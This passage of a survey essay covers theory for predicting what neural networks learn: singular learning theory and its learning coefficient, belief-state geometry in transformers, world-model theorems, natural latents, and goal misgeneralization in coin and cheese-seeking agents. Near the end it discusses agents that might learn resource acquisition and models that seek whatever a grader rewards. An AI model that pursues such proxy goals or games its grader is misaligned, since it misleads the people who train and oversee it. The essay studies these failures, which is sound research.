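Ji and colleagues also asked whether the estimates reflected anything beyond ordinary curvature. When the disturbances were small enough to preserve the model's predictions, the largest correction to the curvature was about 0.03 percent of the estimate at the setting they report. Measuring curvature alone, a much older method, would therefore have given nearly the same numbers. The model could still be singular, because a direction with no curvature is also a sign of a singular model.

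They also tested brackets in natural text, where the correlation at the end of training was 0.16 instead of 0.64. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they had identified the circuit only on artificial strings of brackets, but it is a reason not to assume that results from artificial tasks will carry over.

Tests on simpler models help separate errors in the theory from errors in the estimates. Lakkapragada measured λ in two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and a narrow middle layer of width r. The theoretical value is 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the measurements had the right shape, but its coefficients, about 87.3 and 0.43, were roughly 13 and 14 percent too small.

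The estimates for polynomials were also too low. Lakkapragada argued that the restricted range of inputs let different polynomials compute the same function. But two polynomials that agree on an entire interval have the same coefficients, so the model is still regular and its true λ is unchanged. The estimator is a more likely cause. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, their twentieth power is less than one in a million, so the loss hardly depends on the coefficient of that term. The estimator's pull toward the trained solution then hides almost all of that coefficient's contribution to λ.

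Timaeus reported in 2025 that a few hundred samples often gave consistent estimates of λ in models with billions of parameters, helped by techniques from RMSProp, a training method that adapts the step size for each parameter. But consistent estimates can be wrong. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks, where the true values are known, and found that an RMSProp version systematically overestimated λ for typical solutions, while the plain version underestimated it for solutions with more freedom. Because the error depends on the kind of solution, even comparing estimates from the same sampler can be misleading.

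### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The main objection to the program is still the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who considers the program one of the most interesting in the field, sees this gap as the first of two missing pieces. Since no real training method can carry out ideal Bayesian inference, Kosoy suggests extending the theory to a learner that could run in practice, such as a sampling method that approaches the Bayesian answer over time. Some other geometric quantity might determine how long the sampling takes, just as λ determines how much data a Bayesian learner needs.

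Defenders of the theory have partial replies. Wang and Murfet cite earlier evidence that SGD tends to find the solutions a Bayesian learner would favor, and their own experiments with parentheses provide more. Levine cites Khan and Rue, who derived SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But Carroll and colleagues found networks that kept using ridge regression when the Bayesian theory predicted they would eventually switch to memorizing.

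*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on generalization error for any parameters close enough to one of the best solutions. The bound is smaller where the local λ is smaller. It holds however training reached those parameters, so it covers networks trained by SGD. However, a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the theorem doesn't predict which solution SGD will approach. Like Watanabe's results, it also doesn't cover new kinds of input.

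The second missing piece Kosoy identifies is an explanation of what is special about neural networks. The theorems cover a huge class of singular models, most of which would be useless for recognizing images or writing text. A complete theory would explain why designs like the transformer work so well, or connect λ to a kind of simplicity that people have independent reasons to value.

Joar Skalse made a related criticism in 2023, arguing that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize well in practice, because a model's parameters could be arranged so that bad solutions take up the most volume. The lookup table with a smaller λ than a simple function shows how this could happen. Lau and colleagues replied that the example is contrived and real networks may be different. That is plausible, but Skalse's main point still holds, since the explanation would then depend on facts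 about neural networks that aren't part of the general theorems.

Mathematicians can work on those facts one network design at a time. Levine poses a problem about addition modulo an odd number p, using a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Trained networks often solve this task with waves, and in one known solution each neuron has a single frequency. Levine asks whether every exact solution with the smallest λ has this form. The first interesting case has p = 5 and nine neurons. A proof would show that low λ leads to an understandable algorithm in at least one kind of network, while a counterexample would support Skalse's view.

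### Deep linear networks and opposing staircases

The deep linear network is useful for comparing the two kinds of learning because mathematicians can solve both exactly. The network only multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, so its output is always a linear function of its input. But the loss is not a simple function of the separate matrices, so training can still be complicated.

The smallest example has two parameters and computes w₂w₁x. Suppose the correct multiplier is s, so the loss is ½(s − w₂w₁)². If both parameters start at the same small positive value, they stay equal, and gradient descent in very small steps changes each at the rate w(s − w²). The network's multiplier is a = w², so its rate of change is

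da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is small, its growth rate is roughly proportional to its value, so it stays close to zero for a while and then rises quickly. Growth slows again as a approaches s.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that larger deep linear networks can behave like a collection of these small networks. The relation between inputs and outputs splits into separate patterns, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are suitably scaled and the starting parameters line up with the patterns, the network learns each pattern independently. If the network also has two matrices that start in balance, each pattern follows the equation above. The table gives the solution for two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at a = 0.001.

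| Time | Strong pattern (target 4) | Weak pattern (target 1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 16.99 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 6.24 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

The error drops as the network learns the strong pattern, almost levels off between times 1.5 and 2, and drops again as it learns the weak one. With more patterns and smaller starting values, the curve looks like a staircase. In grokking, by contrast, the training loss is already low by the time performance on new examples improves. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved that some nonlinear two-layer networks also learn in stages, but nobody has an exact account of learning in the networks people use in practice.

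Singular learning theory suggests that as the loss goes down in steps, the complexity of the solution should go up in steps, because a Bayesian learner moves to a more complex solution only if it has a lower loss. Levine asks mathematicians to prove or refute this for deep linear networks and calls the problem "opposing staircases".

The problem is hard even to state precisely. During each level stretch of the curve, the network is near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The usual λ measures how fast the volume of settings with almost the lowest loss shrinks. Near a saddle, some settings have a lower loss than the saddle, so this volume doesn't shrink to zero. Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below.

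This candidate fails even in the two-parameter example. Near the saddle at w₁ = w₂ = 0, the loss differs from the saddle's loss by about s × w₁w₂. The settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's form a narrow cross whose area shrinks like ε ln(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At the solution, the corresponding settings form a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = s, which gives an exponent of 1/2. The proposed measure therefore falls as the network learns, when it should rise. Either complexity at a saddle needs a different measure, or complexity doesn't always rise as the network learns.

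### Predictions, explanations and changes to training

The experiments differ in how much they support the theory because some began with a prediction and others with a measurement.

| Result | Network | Prediction before the result | Changed what training produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero covariance between two tasks, by Adam and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | Yes, confirmed, if the tasks use separate parameters | No |
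| Reweighted tokens control the induction circuit, by Wang and Murfet | 3 million parameters | Yes, confirmed | Yes |
| Added almost nested sequences favor Equal-Count, by Wang and Murfet | Three-layer transformer | Yes, confirmed, including the change in λ | Yes |
| Added almost equal sequences favor Nested, by Wang and Murfet | Three-layer transformer | Yes for the direction, but wrong about λ | Yes |
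| λ grows linearly with p and K, by Cullen and colleagues | One hidden layer | Yes, confirmed, but parameter counting predicts nearly the same | No |
| λ falls during grokking, by Cullen and colleagues | One hidden layer | Only the general idea; the formulas don't predict it | No |
| Geometry tracks the importance of components, by Ji and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | Yes, partly confirmed, mostly as a trend across the model | No |
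| Stages of training in language models | 3 million parameters | Only that there would be stages | No |
| Maps and clusters of images and text | Up to 1.4 billion parameters | No, explained afterwards | No |

Researchers have used the theory to change training only in transformers with at most three layers. At the largest scale, they have so far only taken measurements.

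## Using models of ideal reasoning to predict what networks learn

Singular learning theory predicts which of two solutions a Bayesian learner will prefer, but the learning coefficient doesn't reveal what either solution represents about the world. To study this, some researchers work out what an ideal reasoner would have to keep track of to do the task well, and predict that a successfully trained network will keep track of the same things. They can do this without believing that future AI systems will be idealized agents. The ideal reasoner is only a hypothesis about trained networks, which experiments can refute.

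### Belief states

An observer who can't see which state a process is in can only assign a probability to each possible state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats three steps. It prints a 0, then a 1, then either a 0 or a 1 at random. The observer knows this rule but starts reading at an unknown point, so each step has a 1/3 probability of coming next.

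Suppose the first token is a 0. The observer updates by Bayes's rule, and the process then moves on by one step:

1. The fixed 0 always prints a 0, which gives 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The fixed 1 would come next.
2. The fixed 1 never prints a 0, which gives 0.
3. The random step prints a 0 half the time, which gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 0 would come next.

These add up to 1/2. Dividing by that total gives a probability of 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. In general, let η be the list of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the chances that each state prints the token x and moves to each other state. The new belief state is

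η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random step next | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The last two rows show why an ideal observer needs more than the probabilities for the next token. After both "0, 1" and "1, 0", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for the token after that are very different in the two cases. A network that treated the two cases as the same would predict the next token equally well but the following one worse.

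Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each sequence of tokens leads to one point, and for many processes the points form a fractal. Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives the exact pattern from the process alone.

### The predicted shape inside a transformer

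Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on a process with hidden states would contain the geometric pattern formed by an ideal observer's beliefs about those states. They tested this with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, three tokens and a fractal pattern of belief states. They trained a small transformer only to predict the next token, then recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of the residual stream that best matched the ideal observer's belief states, and this projection showed the fractal.

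A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the belief states so that each belonged to the wrong input, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle. The fractal was missing at the start of training and appeared gradually as the network's predictions improved.

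In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token probabilities carry the same information, so this experiment couldn't show that the network represented anything more than its next prediction. A second process could, because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. It generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations of the belief states closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). They matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The pattern appeared only when all the layers were taken together, not in any single layer.

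This result might be expected if any good predictor must contain the information it needs for predicting. That is a theorem for recurrent networks, which carry a single summary of the past forward from token to token. It is less obvious for transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens at every step. The information also didn't have to be arranged so simply. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the second process perfectly, and its belief states can't be read off by a linear map. Training therefore finds a linear arrangement that ideal prediction doesn't require. Shai and colleagues showed that the network represents these beliefs, but not that it calculates them with anything like Bayes's rule.

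### Several hidden processes at once

Real text depends on many hidden things at once, such as the topic, the speaker and the grammar of the sentence. A belief state over every combination of them would be impossibly large, as in the world with 300 yes-or-no facts. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Simplex, which had led the 2024 work, asked how networks deal with this.

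In one experiment, five small processes ran side by side, and their outputs were combined into a single token out of 432 possible ones. Nothing in a token revealed that it had five parts. Each process had three underlying dimensions, so a joint belief state needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent, an observer loses nothing by tracking each one separately, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Two of the processes were of a generalized kind whose states don't have to be probabilities, so the prediction covers more than ordinary belief states.

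After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's residual stream. Tracking the five processes separately would require 10 dimensions to reach that level, while tracking them jointly would require 135. The main network's residual stream had 120 numbers, too few for the full joint belief state, but networks with 480 gave similar results. The network also represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream.

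The researchers then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are real ends up with interdependent beliefs about the five processes, so tracking the processes separately makes predictions worse. The networks still began by tracking them separately, and all settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the share of random tokens. With 20 percent noise they stayed close to that number, but with more noise they later added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

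Here the ideal observer gives the wrong prediction for much of training because the networks start with a simple approximation and move to the accurate solution later, if at all. Singular learning theory predicts a similar progression from simple to accurate solutions, although Shai and colleagues counted dimensions and did not measure the learning coefficient.

### Tests on language models

Nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the ideal belief states. Three studies from 2026 get around this in different ways.

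In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing language model, Gemma-2-9B, for the triangles and pyramids that belief states would form. Levinson grouped the features a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer and picked out 13 groups whose joint activity seemed to fill such a shape. But features that divide up a range of contexts can produce the same shape, so Levinson tested whether a point's position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed for points near the corners or points in the interior. According to the reported results, none of three randomly assembled groups passed, although one caption contradicts this.

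The most suggestive group seemed to track grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person. When Levinson pushed the model's activity toward a corner, the model's text changed to match that corner more often than for any other group. But this group failed the test for interior points, where the model should be uncertain between the corners and a belief state should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. They are the only ones of the three that concern belief states arising from natural text.

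Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, planted a hidden variable in text so that the right answer would be known. A language model wrote about 100 million tokens while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and at each token the push had a 5 percent chance of moving to a neighboring direction. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text and compared it with an ideal observer who knew the writer model and the ring.

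A linear readout from the new network matched the ideal belief state with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, scored an R² of 0.41 on the same text. Most of the match therefore came from recognizing the eight directions, and only the remaining 0.08 can be credited to knowledge of how the hidden variable moves. The first network's internal arrangement of the eight directions was better evidence of that knowledge. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight items on a ring, the true order fit the first network's activity best, but it did not stand out in the second network.

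The largest study, also from Simplex, is *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used six open models trained on ordinary data. The researchers gave each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden-state processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models had to infer each process from the letters while tracking its hidden state. Late in the sequences, linear readouts recovered the ideal belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

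Those values overstate the result somewhat. For three of the four families of processes, readouts also did surprisingly well when the letters came from a simpler process without long-range patterns. But they usually did better on the real processes, and the size of the gap varied as the theory predicts. The models' predictions were also less impressive than their belief states. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an observer who remembers only the last three to five letters.

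Balcells and colleagues then edited a model's activity to match a different belief state, and the model's predictions moved toward the ones that this belief implies. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This goes further than the 2024 experiments, which only read beliefs out. However, each belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and that part alone could be responsible for the change. The experiments also used processes that the models could predict well, and sequences of F's, Q's and V's are very different from conversation.

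### What an agent's choices reveal

A second group of results starts from the behavior of agents that act, whereas belief states concern systems that predict. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved the much weaker result that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that response could be trivial. Richens and Everitt (2024) offer a more precise replacement in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

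A medical example shows how their proof works. An agent chooses between two treatments and scores a point for each patient cured. Treatment 2 always cures 60 percent of patients. Treatment 1 cures 90 percent of patients who have a certain hidden factor and an unknown share x of those who don't. Experimenters set the probability of the factor, tell the agent what it is, and watch which treatment the agent picks. As they raise the probability, the agent switches from treatment 2 to treatment 1 at 50 percent. An optimal agent switches where the two treatments are equally good:

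0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × x = 0.6

The solution is x = 0.3, so the agent acts as if treatment 1 cures 30 percent of patients without the factor. If it had switched at 40 percent, the same calculation would have given 40 percent.

How close 30 percent is to the true cure rate depends on the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the score it gets. If the regret is never more than 3 percentage points, the two treatments must be within 3 points of each other at the switch. Then 0.45 + 0.5x is between 0.57 and 0.63, so x is between 24 and 36 percent. The estimate can be off by up to twice the maximum regret, and it is exact when the regret is zero.

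The general proof repeats this step many times. Experimenters mix a change they want to learn about with one that fixes every variable, so the known scoring rule gives the value of each choice under the second change. They can then calculate one unknown probability from the mixture at which the agent switches its choice. They compare these probabilities to identify causes. If forcing one variable to a new value changes the probabilities of another, the first affects the second.

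Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with zero regret under all such changes reveals the causal model of everything that affects its score, including variables it can't observe. The result holds for almost all decision problems, with exceptions such as problems where a variable changes only the spread of the scores, not their average. If the agent has a small regret δ, the errors in the recovered model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well under these changes.

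The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision must not influence the variables that determine its score. The second condition allows diagnosis and classification but excludes most of what people mean by acting in the world, though Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend further.

### Agents that pursue goals over many steps

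The successor, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covers agents whose actions do change their environment. The agent receives goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, sometimes with a choice between two such sequences. It counts as competent if it achieves every goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem is that the agent's choices then determine the probability P of each outcome of each action, with an error of at most

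√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, still reveals the probability to within 0.07 if it maintains that rate on goals with 1,001 subgoals. For rare outcomes, the error can exceed the probability itself. If the true probability is 1 percent, the agent with δ = 0.1 and 101 subgoals could be off by 1.5 percentage points, so it might not know that the outcome can happen.

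The algorithm recovers P by having the agent choose between bets. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 80 percent of the time. The agent can aim for the door to open on each of ten pushes or to stay shut on each of k pushes, and its first action must reveal which goal it chose. Ten openings in a row have about an 11 percent chance. One failure has a 20 percent chance, so a good agent bets on failure when k = 1. Two failures in a row have only a 4 percent chance, so it switches to openings when k = 2. The algorithm takes the midpoint, k = 1.5, as the point of indifference and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^1.5, which gives about 79 percent. Longer sequences give finer estimates, so the error bound shrinks as n grows.

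| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | A single decision that doesn't affect the relevant environment | Goals with up to n subgoals in sequence |
| What the agent sees | Possibly only part of the environment | The complete state at every step |
| What it must cope with | All mixtures of local changes to the environment, each announced in advance | All goals up to depth n, though the proof uses only a few |
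| What its choices determine | Causes and probabilities | The probability of each outcome of each action |
| Error | Proportional to δ when δ is small | Shrinks like 1/√n |

Richens and colleagues also require a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. They proved that the result fails for agents that care only about what happens right after their first action. Such an agent can choose perfectly even though its choices don't constrain what the probabilities could be, so planning ahead requires a world model but competence alone does not.

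*World Models in Pieces* (2026) uses the same definition of competence to approach the question from the other direction. If a plan succeeds often enough in a model but fails too often in the real environment, the model must have errors above a certain size. This threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so small errors can make a long plan fail.

### Whether the model is inside the agent

Neither paper tests its theorem on a network that had to develop a world model for itself. Richens and Everitt simulated agents with various levels of regret in 1,000 random environments and measured how well their method recovered the causes. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, but those agents learned an explicit model from random exploration and planned with it, so there was no doubt that they had one.

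That experiment was still informative about the recovery method, which had access only to the agents' choices. For agents trained on 500 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.17 with 10 subgoals and 0.16 with 600, because goals with more subgoals can't reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't have. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.03 over the same range. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. So the theorem's worst-case condition is probably stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

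Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems only show what an observer can work out from behavior. A machine with the instruction "use treatment 1 if the factor has a probability above 50 percent" switches treatments at the same point as a doctor who has studied the disease. An observer could work out the same 30 percent from its behavior, but the machine doesn't store a cure rate. Richens and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show that an agent uses a world model for planning, and Levine adds that the 2024 theorem leaves open whether the agent represents one at all. In a large environment, a list of separate instructions would be impossibly long, which makes a compact internal model likely. But that argument depends on the limits of real networks, which the theorems don't include.

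Researchers have to look inside a network to settle this. In a well-known case that Richens and Everitt discuss, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented the position on the board, and when the researchers edited that representation, its predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. The belief-state experiments provide the same kind of evidence. The weakness of this evidence, as Richens and colleagues note, is that researchers choose in advance what to look for and train a readout to find it, so part of the model may be in the readout rather than the network.

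The two approaches also don't cover the same situations. Belief states matter when part of the world is hidden, but the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything. Richens and colleagues don't know what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. The 2024 theorem allows hidden variables but only a single decision. Neither theorem covers an AI agent that works for hours with incomplete information.

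### Shared concepts

All of this work describes the world in variables the researchers picked. Infinitely many hidden-state processes can generate exactly the same data, so two systems could make identical predictions but divide up the world differently. If an AI system's concepts had no counterpart in human ones, even a perfect copy of its world model would be of little use to people.

In John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents, a latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. As Levine summarizes their result, if two models make the same predictions and their latents meet certain conditions, each model's latents must translate into the other's, and this remains approximately true if the conditions hold only approximately.

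Suppose, for example, that a coin is either fair or lands heads 70 percent of the time, and two people each flip it 1,000 times. Once the type of coin is known, one person's flips give no further information about the other's. Each person can also work out the type almost perfectly from their own flips. Now suppose an alien's model has no concept of a coin's type but uses some other variable Z, which also makes the two sets of flips independent. Given Z, the two people's conclusions about the type are independent, yet they almost always agree. This is possible only if Z almost completely determines the type, which means the alien's concept contains the information in the human one.

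The argument works only if the evidence is redundant. If each person flipped the coin only once, neither could tell which type it was, and the alien's variable would not have to contain the type. So how widely the theory applies depends on how often the same fact shows up in many separate places, as the coin's type does in the 1,000 flips.

Sam Eisenstat's work on condensation addresses the same question using probability theory. Levine describes it as a study of how an agent's concepts condense out of its predictive state, which is the information about the past that the agent needs to make predictions.

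The experiments on belief states don't test either theory, because the experimenters built the hidden states into the data and then looked for those states. To test natural latents directly, researchers would take two networks that make similar predictions, look in each for variables that meet the theory's conditions, and check whether those variables can be translated between the networks. A failure to translate would refute the theory's use for networks only if the conditions held, so the researchers would also have to measure how redundant the evidence was.

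### Ideal predictors and ideal agents

The classical idealized agent has beliefs and a utility function. The experiments on networks support only the beliefs part of this model, and none of the networks needed a utility function. Training on next-token prediction rewards accurate probabilities, and Bayes's rule gives the most accurate ones available, so a network that trains well should approximate it.

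In the world-model theorems, someone other than the agent sets the goals. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Leonard Savage's classic theorem, in which anyone whose preferences are consistent enough acts as if they had beliefs and a utility function. Beliefs assigned in that way may have nothing to do with the real world, and one could assign them even to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent succeeds at the goals it is given, not that its preferences are consistent. Their theorem therefore avoids the dispute over coherence theorems, but it also provides no evidence that capable systems will have consistent goals of their own. Levine notes that when neither the goal nor the model is known, many combinations of the two fit the same behavior.

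Even as a model of prediction, the ideal observer becomes less helpful as the task grows. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a full belief state for natural language or a board game would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network has to leave some of it out. An ideal observer leaves nothing out, so it can't be used to predict what a network will drop. The experiments with five processes suggest that networks drop the dependencies between things that are nearly independent. A theory of limited reasoners might explain why, but logical induction, the best-known one, describes only how they behave in the long run.

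The ideal observer also learns only what can be inferred from the data, so the red doors in the maze would leave it uncertain too. The 2024 theorem implies that an agent that keeps succeeding however people change its environment must have an accurate causal model. But Richens and Everitt add that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data doesn't determine, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee that it has learned one.

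## Whether a theory of training can predict goals

Agent foundations starts from an agent's goals, but neither the experiments on belief states nor singular learning theory predicts which goals a trained network will have. Levine writes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from how it was trained would be an important advance in AI safety. Work from 2026 addresses parts of that problem.

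### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still navigated the level skillfully but no longer went for the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier imagined the same failure with red doors.

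Levine reduces the game to one dimension to make the prediction problem exact. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no choices. The coin is at the right end except in a fraction ε of training episodes, when its position is random. After training, the network is tested in a state where "move right" and "go to the coin" require different moves. A theory would have to predict the probability, over random starting parameters, that the network moves right, given ε, the number of neurons, and how the input encodes the game.

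For linear policies, a theorem shows that the answer depends on the encoding and not on the starting parameters. For example, suppose a policy computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and moves right if the result is positive. The input x₁ is always 1, and x₂ is 2 if the coin is to the right and −2 if it is to the left. With ε = 0, every training example is (1, 2) and the correct move is always to the right.

1. Every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (1, 2) to the parameters. After steps that add up to g, they have grown by (g, 2g).
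2. If the coin is now on the left, the input is (1, −2). Training has changed the score for this input by g − 4g = −3g.
3. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so g grows without limit. Whatever the starting parameters were, the score eventually becomes negative and the policy goes left, to the coin.

If the encoding used 2 for the constant input and ±1 for the coin, training would change the score by +3g, and the policy would end up moving right, away from the coin. The starting point did matter in the earlier maze example, because the squared loss reached zero and training stopped there.

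The eventual behavior can take a long time to appear. If the first policy starts at (3, 0), it initially moves right in both situations. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about 6,000 steps to start going left when the coin is on the left, and by then the training loss is only 0.0003. Developers who stopped training earlier would get a policy that moves right in both situations.

Levine notes that, under certain assumptions about convergence, the standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the same answer as for linear policies. For networks of finite width, the problem is open for every ε, including zero, and even for two neurons. The first layer of such a network produces its own encoding, which changes during training and depends on where training started.

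Experiments on larger systems also suggest that the input matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features were one driver of the agents' behavior there. In the linear example, the more salient input is the one with the larger numbers, but nobody has a comparable definition of salience for a video game.

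### Regret in place of loss

The coin agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. Watanabe's theorems don't cover this, because there are no correct answers to predict and the agent's own behavior determines its data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward of the current policy. They give a parameter setting w a posterior weight proportional to

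e^(−nGₙ(w)) × (the prior weight of w)

where n is the number of episodes seen and Gₙ(w) is the regret of w estimated from them. Because earlier versions of the agent generated those episodes, each one counts in proportion to how much more likely w would have been to take the same actions. If an earlier version took each of two actions with probability 0.5 and w would take each with probability 0.9, the episode's weight is (0.9 ÷ 0.5)² = 3.24. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the environment works, because the environment's own probabilities cancel.

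Under their assumptions, the free energy of a region is again nG + λ ln n to leading order. The main assumption is that no episode can earn more than the best average reward from its starting state. This is true in a deterministic world if the network can represent an optimal policy, but not in a card game, where a lucky hand can earn more than the average.

The formula implies that a Bayesian learner moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. Elliott and colleagues predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would do the same, with regret falling in sudden drops between plateaus and λ rising at each drop. The prediction about λ was more informative, because other researchers had already seen learning in stages.

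They tested it with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The longer the mouse took, the smaller the reward. They estimated λ in 25 trained networks.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
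| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, going through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Both predictions held. The estimates of λ rose quickly at each transition as regret fell, so these networks showed the opposing staircases that Levine asks mathematicians to prove occur in deep linear networks. In the last phase, λ drifted downward while the behavior stayed the same, which Elliott and colleagues interpret as a shift to simpler representations of the same policy.

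If training stops in the second phase, the result is goal misgeneralization. The mouse still reaches the cheese in about 57 percent of training episodes, so a designer who checked only the reward might think it was looking for cheese, but badly. An earlier study put the cheese in the corner in every episode and found that the agent learned to seek the corner and never progressed further.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much varied training it would take to get past this phase, although Elliott and colleagues did not do this calculation. In the main setting, the corner policy's regret is about 0.37 higher than that of the best policy. With the average estimates of λ, a Bayesian learner would switch to seeking the cheese after about 4,600 episodes. If the cheese were in a random cell in only 1 percent of episodes, the gap in regret would be sixty times smaller and the switch would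 come after about 420,000 episodes. With no random episodes there is no gap, so the learner would never switch from the simpler corner policy. These numbers are only illustrative, because the estimates of λ vary a lot between networks and nobody knows how to convert a Bayesian learner's episodes into steps of gradient descent.

The details of the reward mattered too. When the penalty for delay was smaller, the agents took longer to reach the second phase, and in some settings they skipped it. Elliott and colleagues could describe the phases because they could inspect the policy in all 14,520 states of the game and recognize the mouse's behavior. The theory compares two regions of parameters by their regret and λ, but a person has to recognize that one of them corresponds to wanting to reach a corner. Even then the description is rough, since a mouse that goes to the corner by way of the cheese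 could be said to want either.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same preference for simplicity could produce more worrying goals. An agent trained in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, or one habit that helps in most of them, such as acquiring resources. The single habit might be simpler to represent, so a Bayesian learner could favor it even if it earned slightly less reward.

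### When the reward itself is the proxy

Another habit that works almost everywhere is finding out what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

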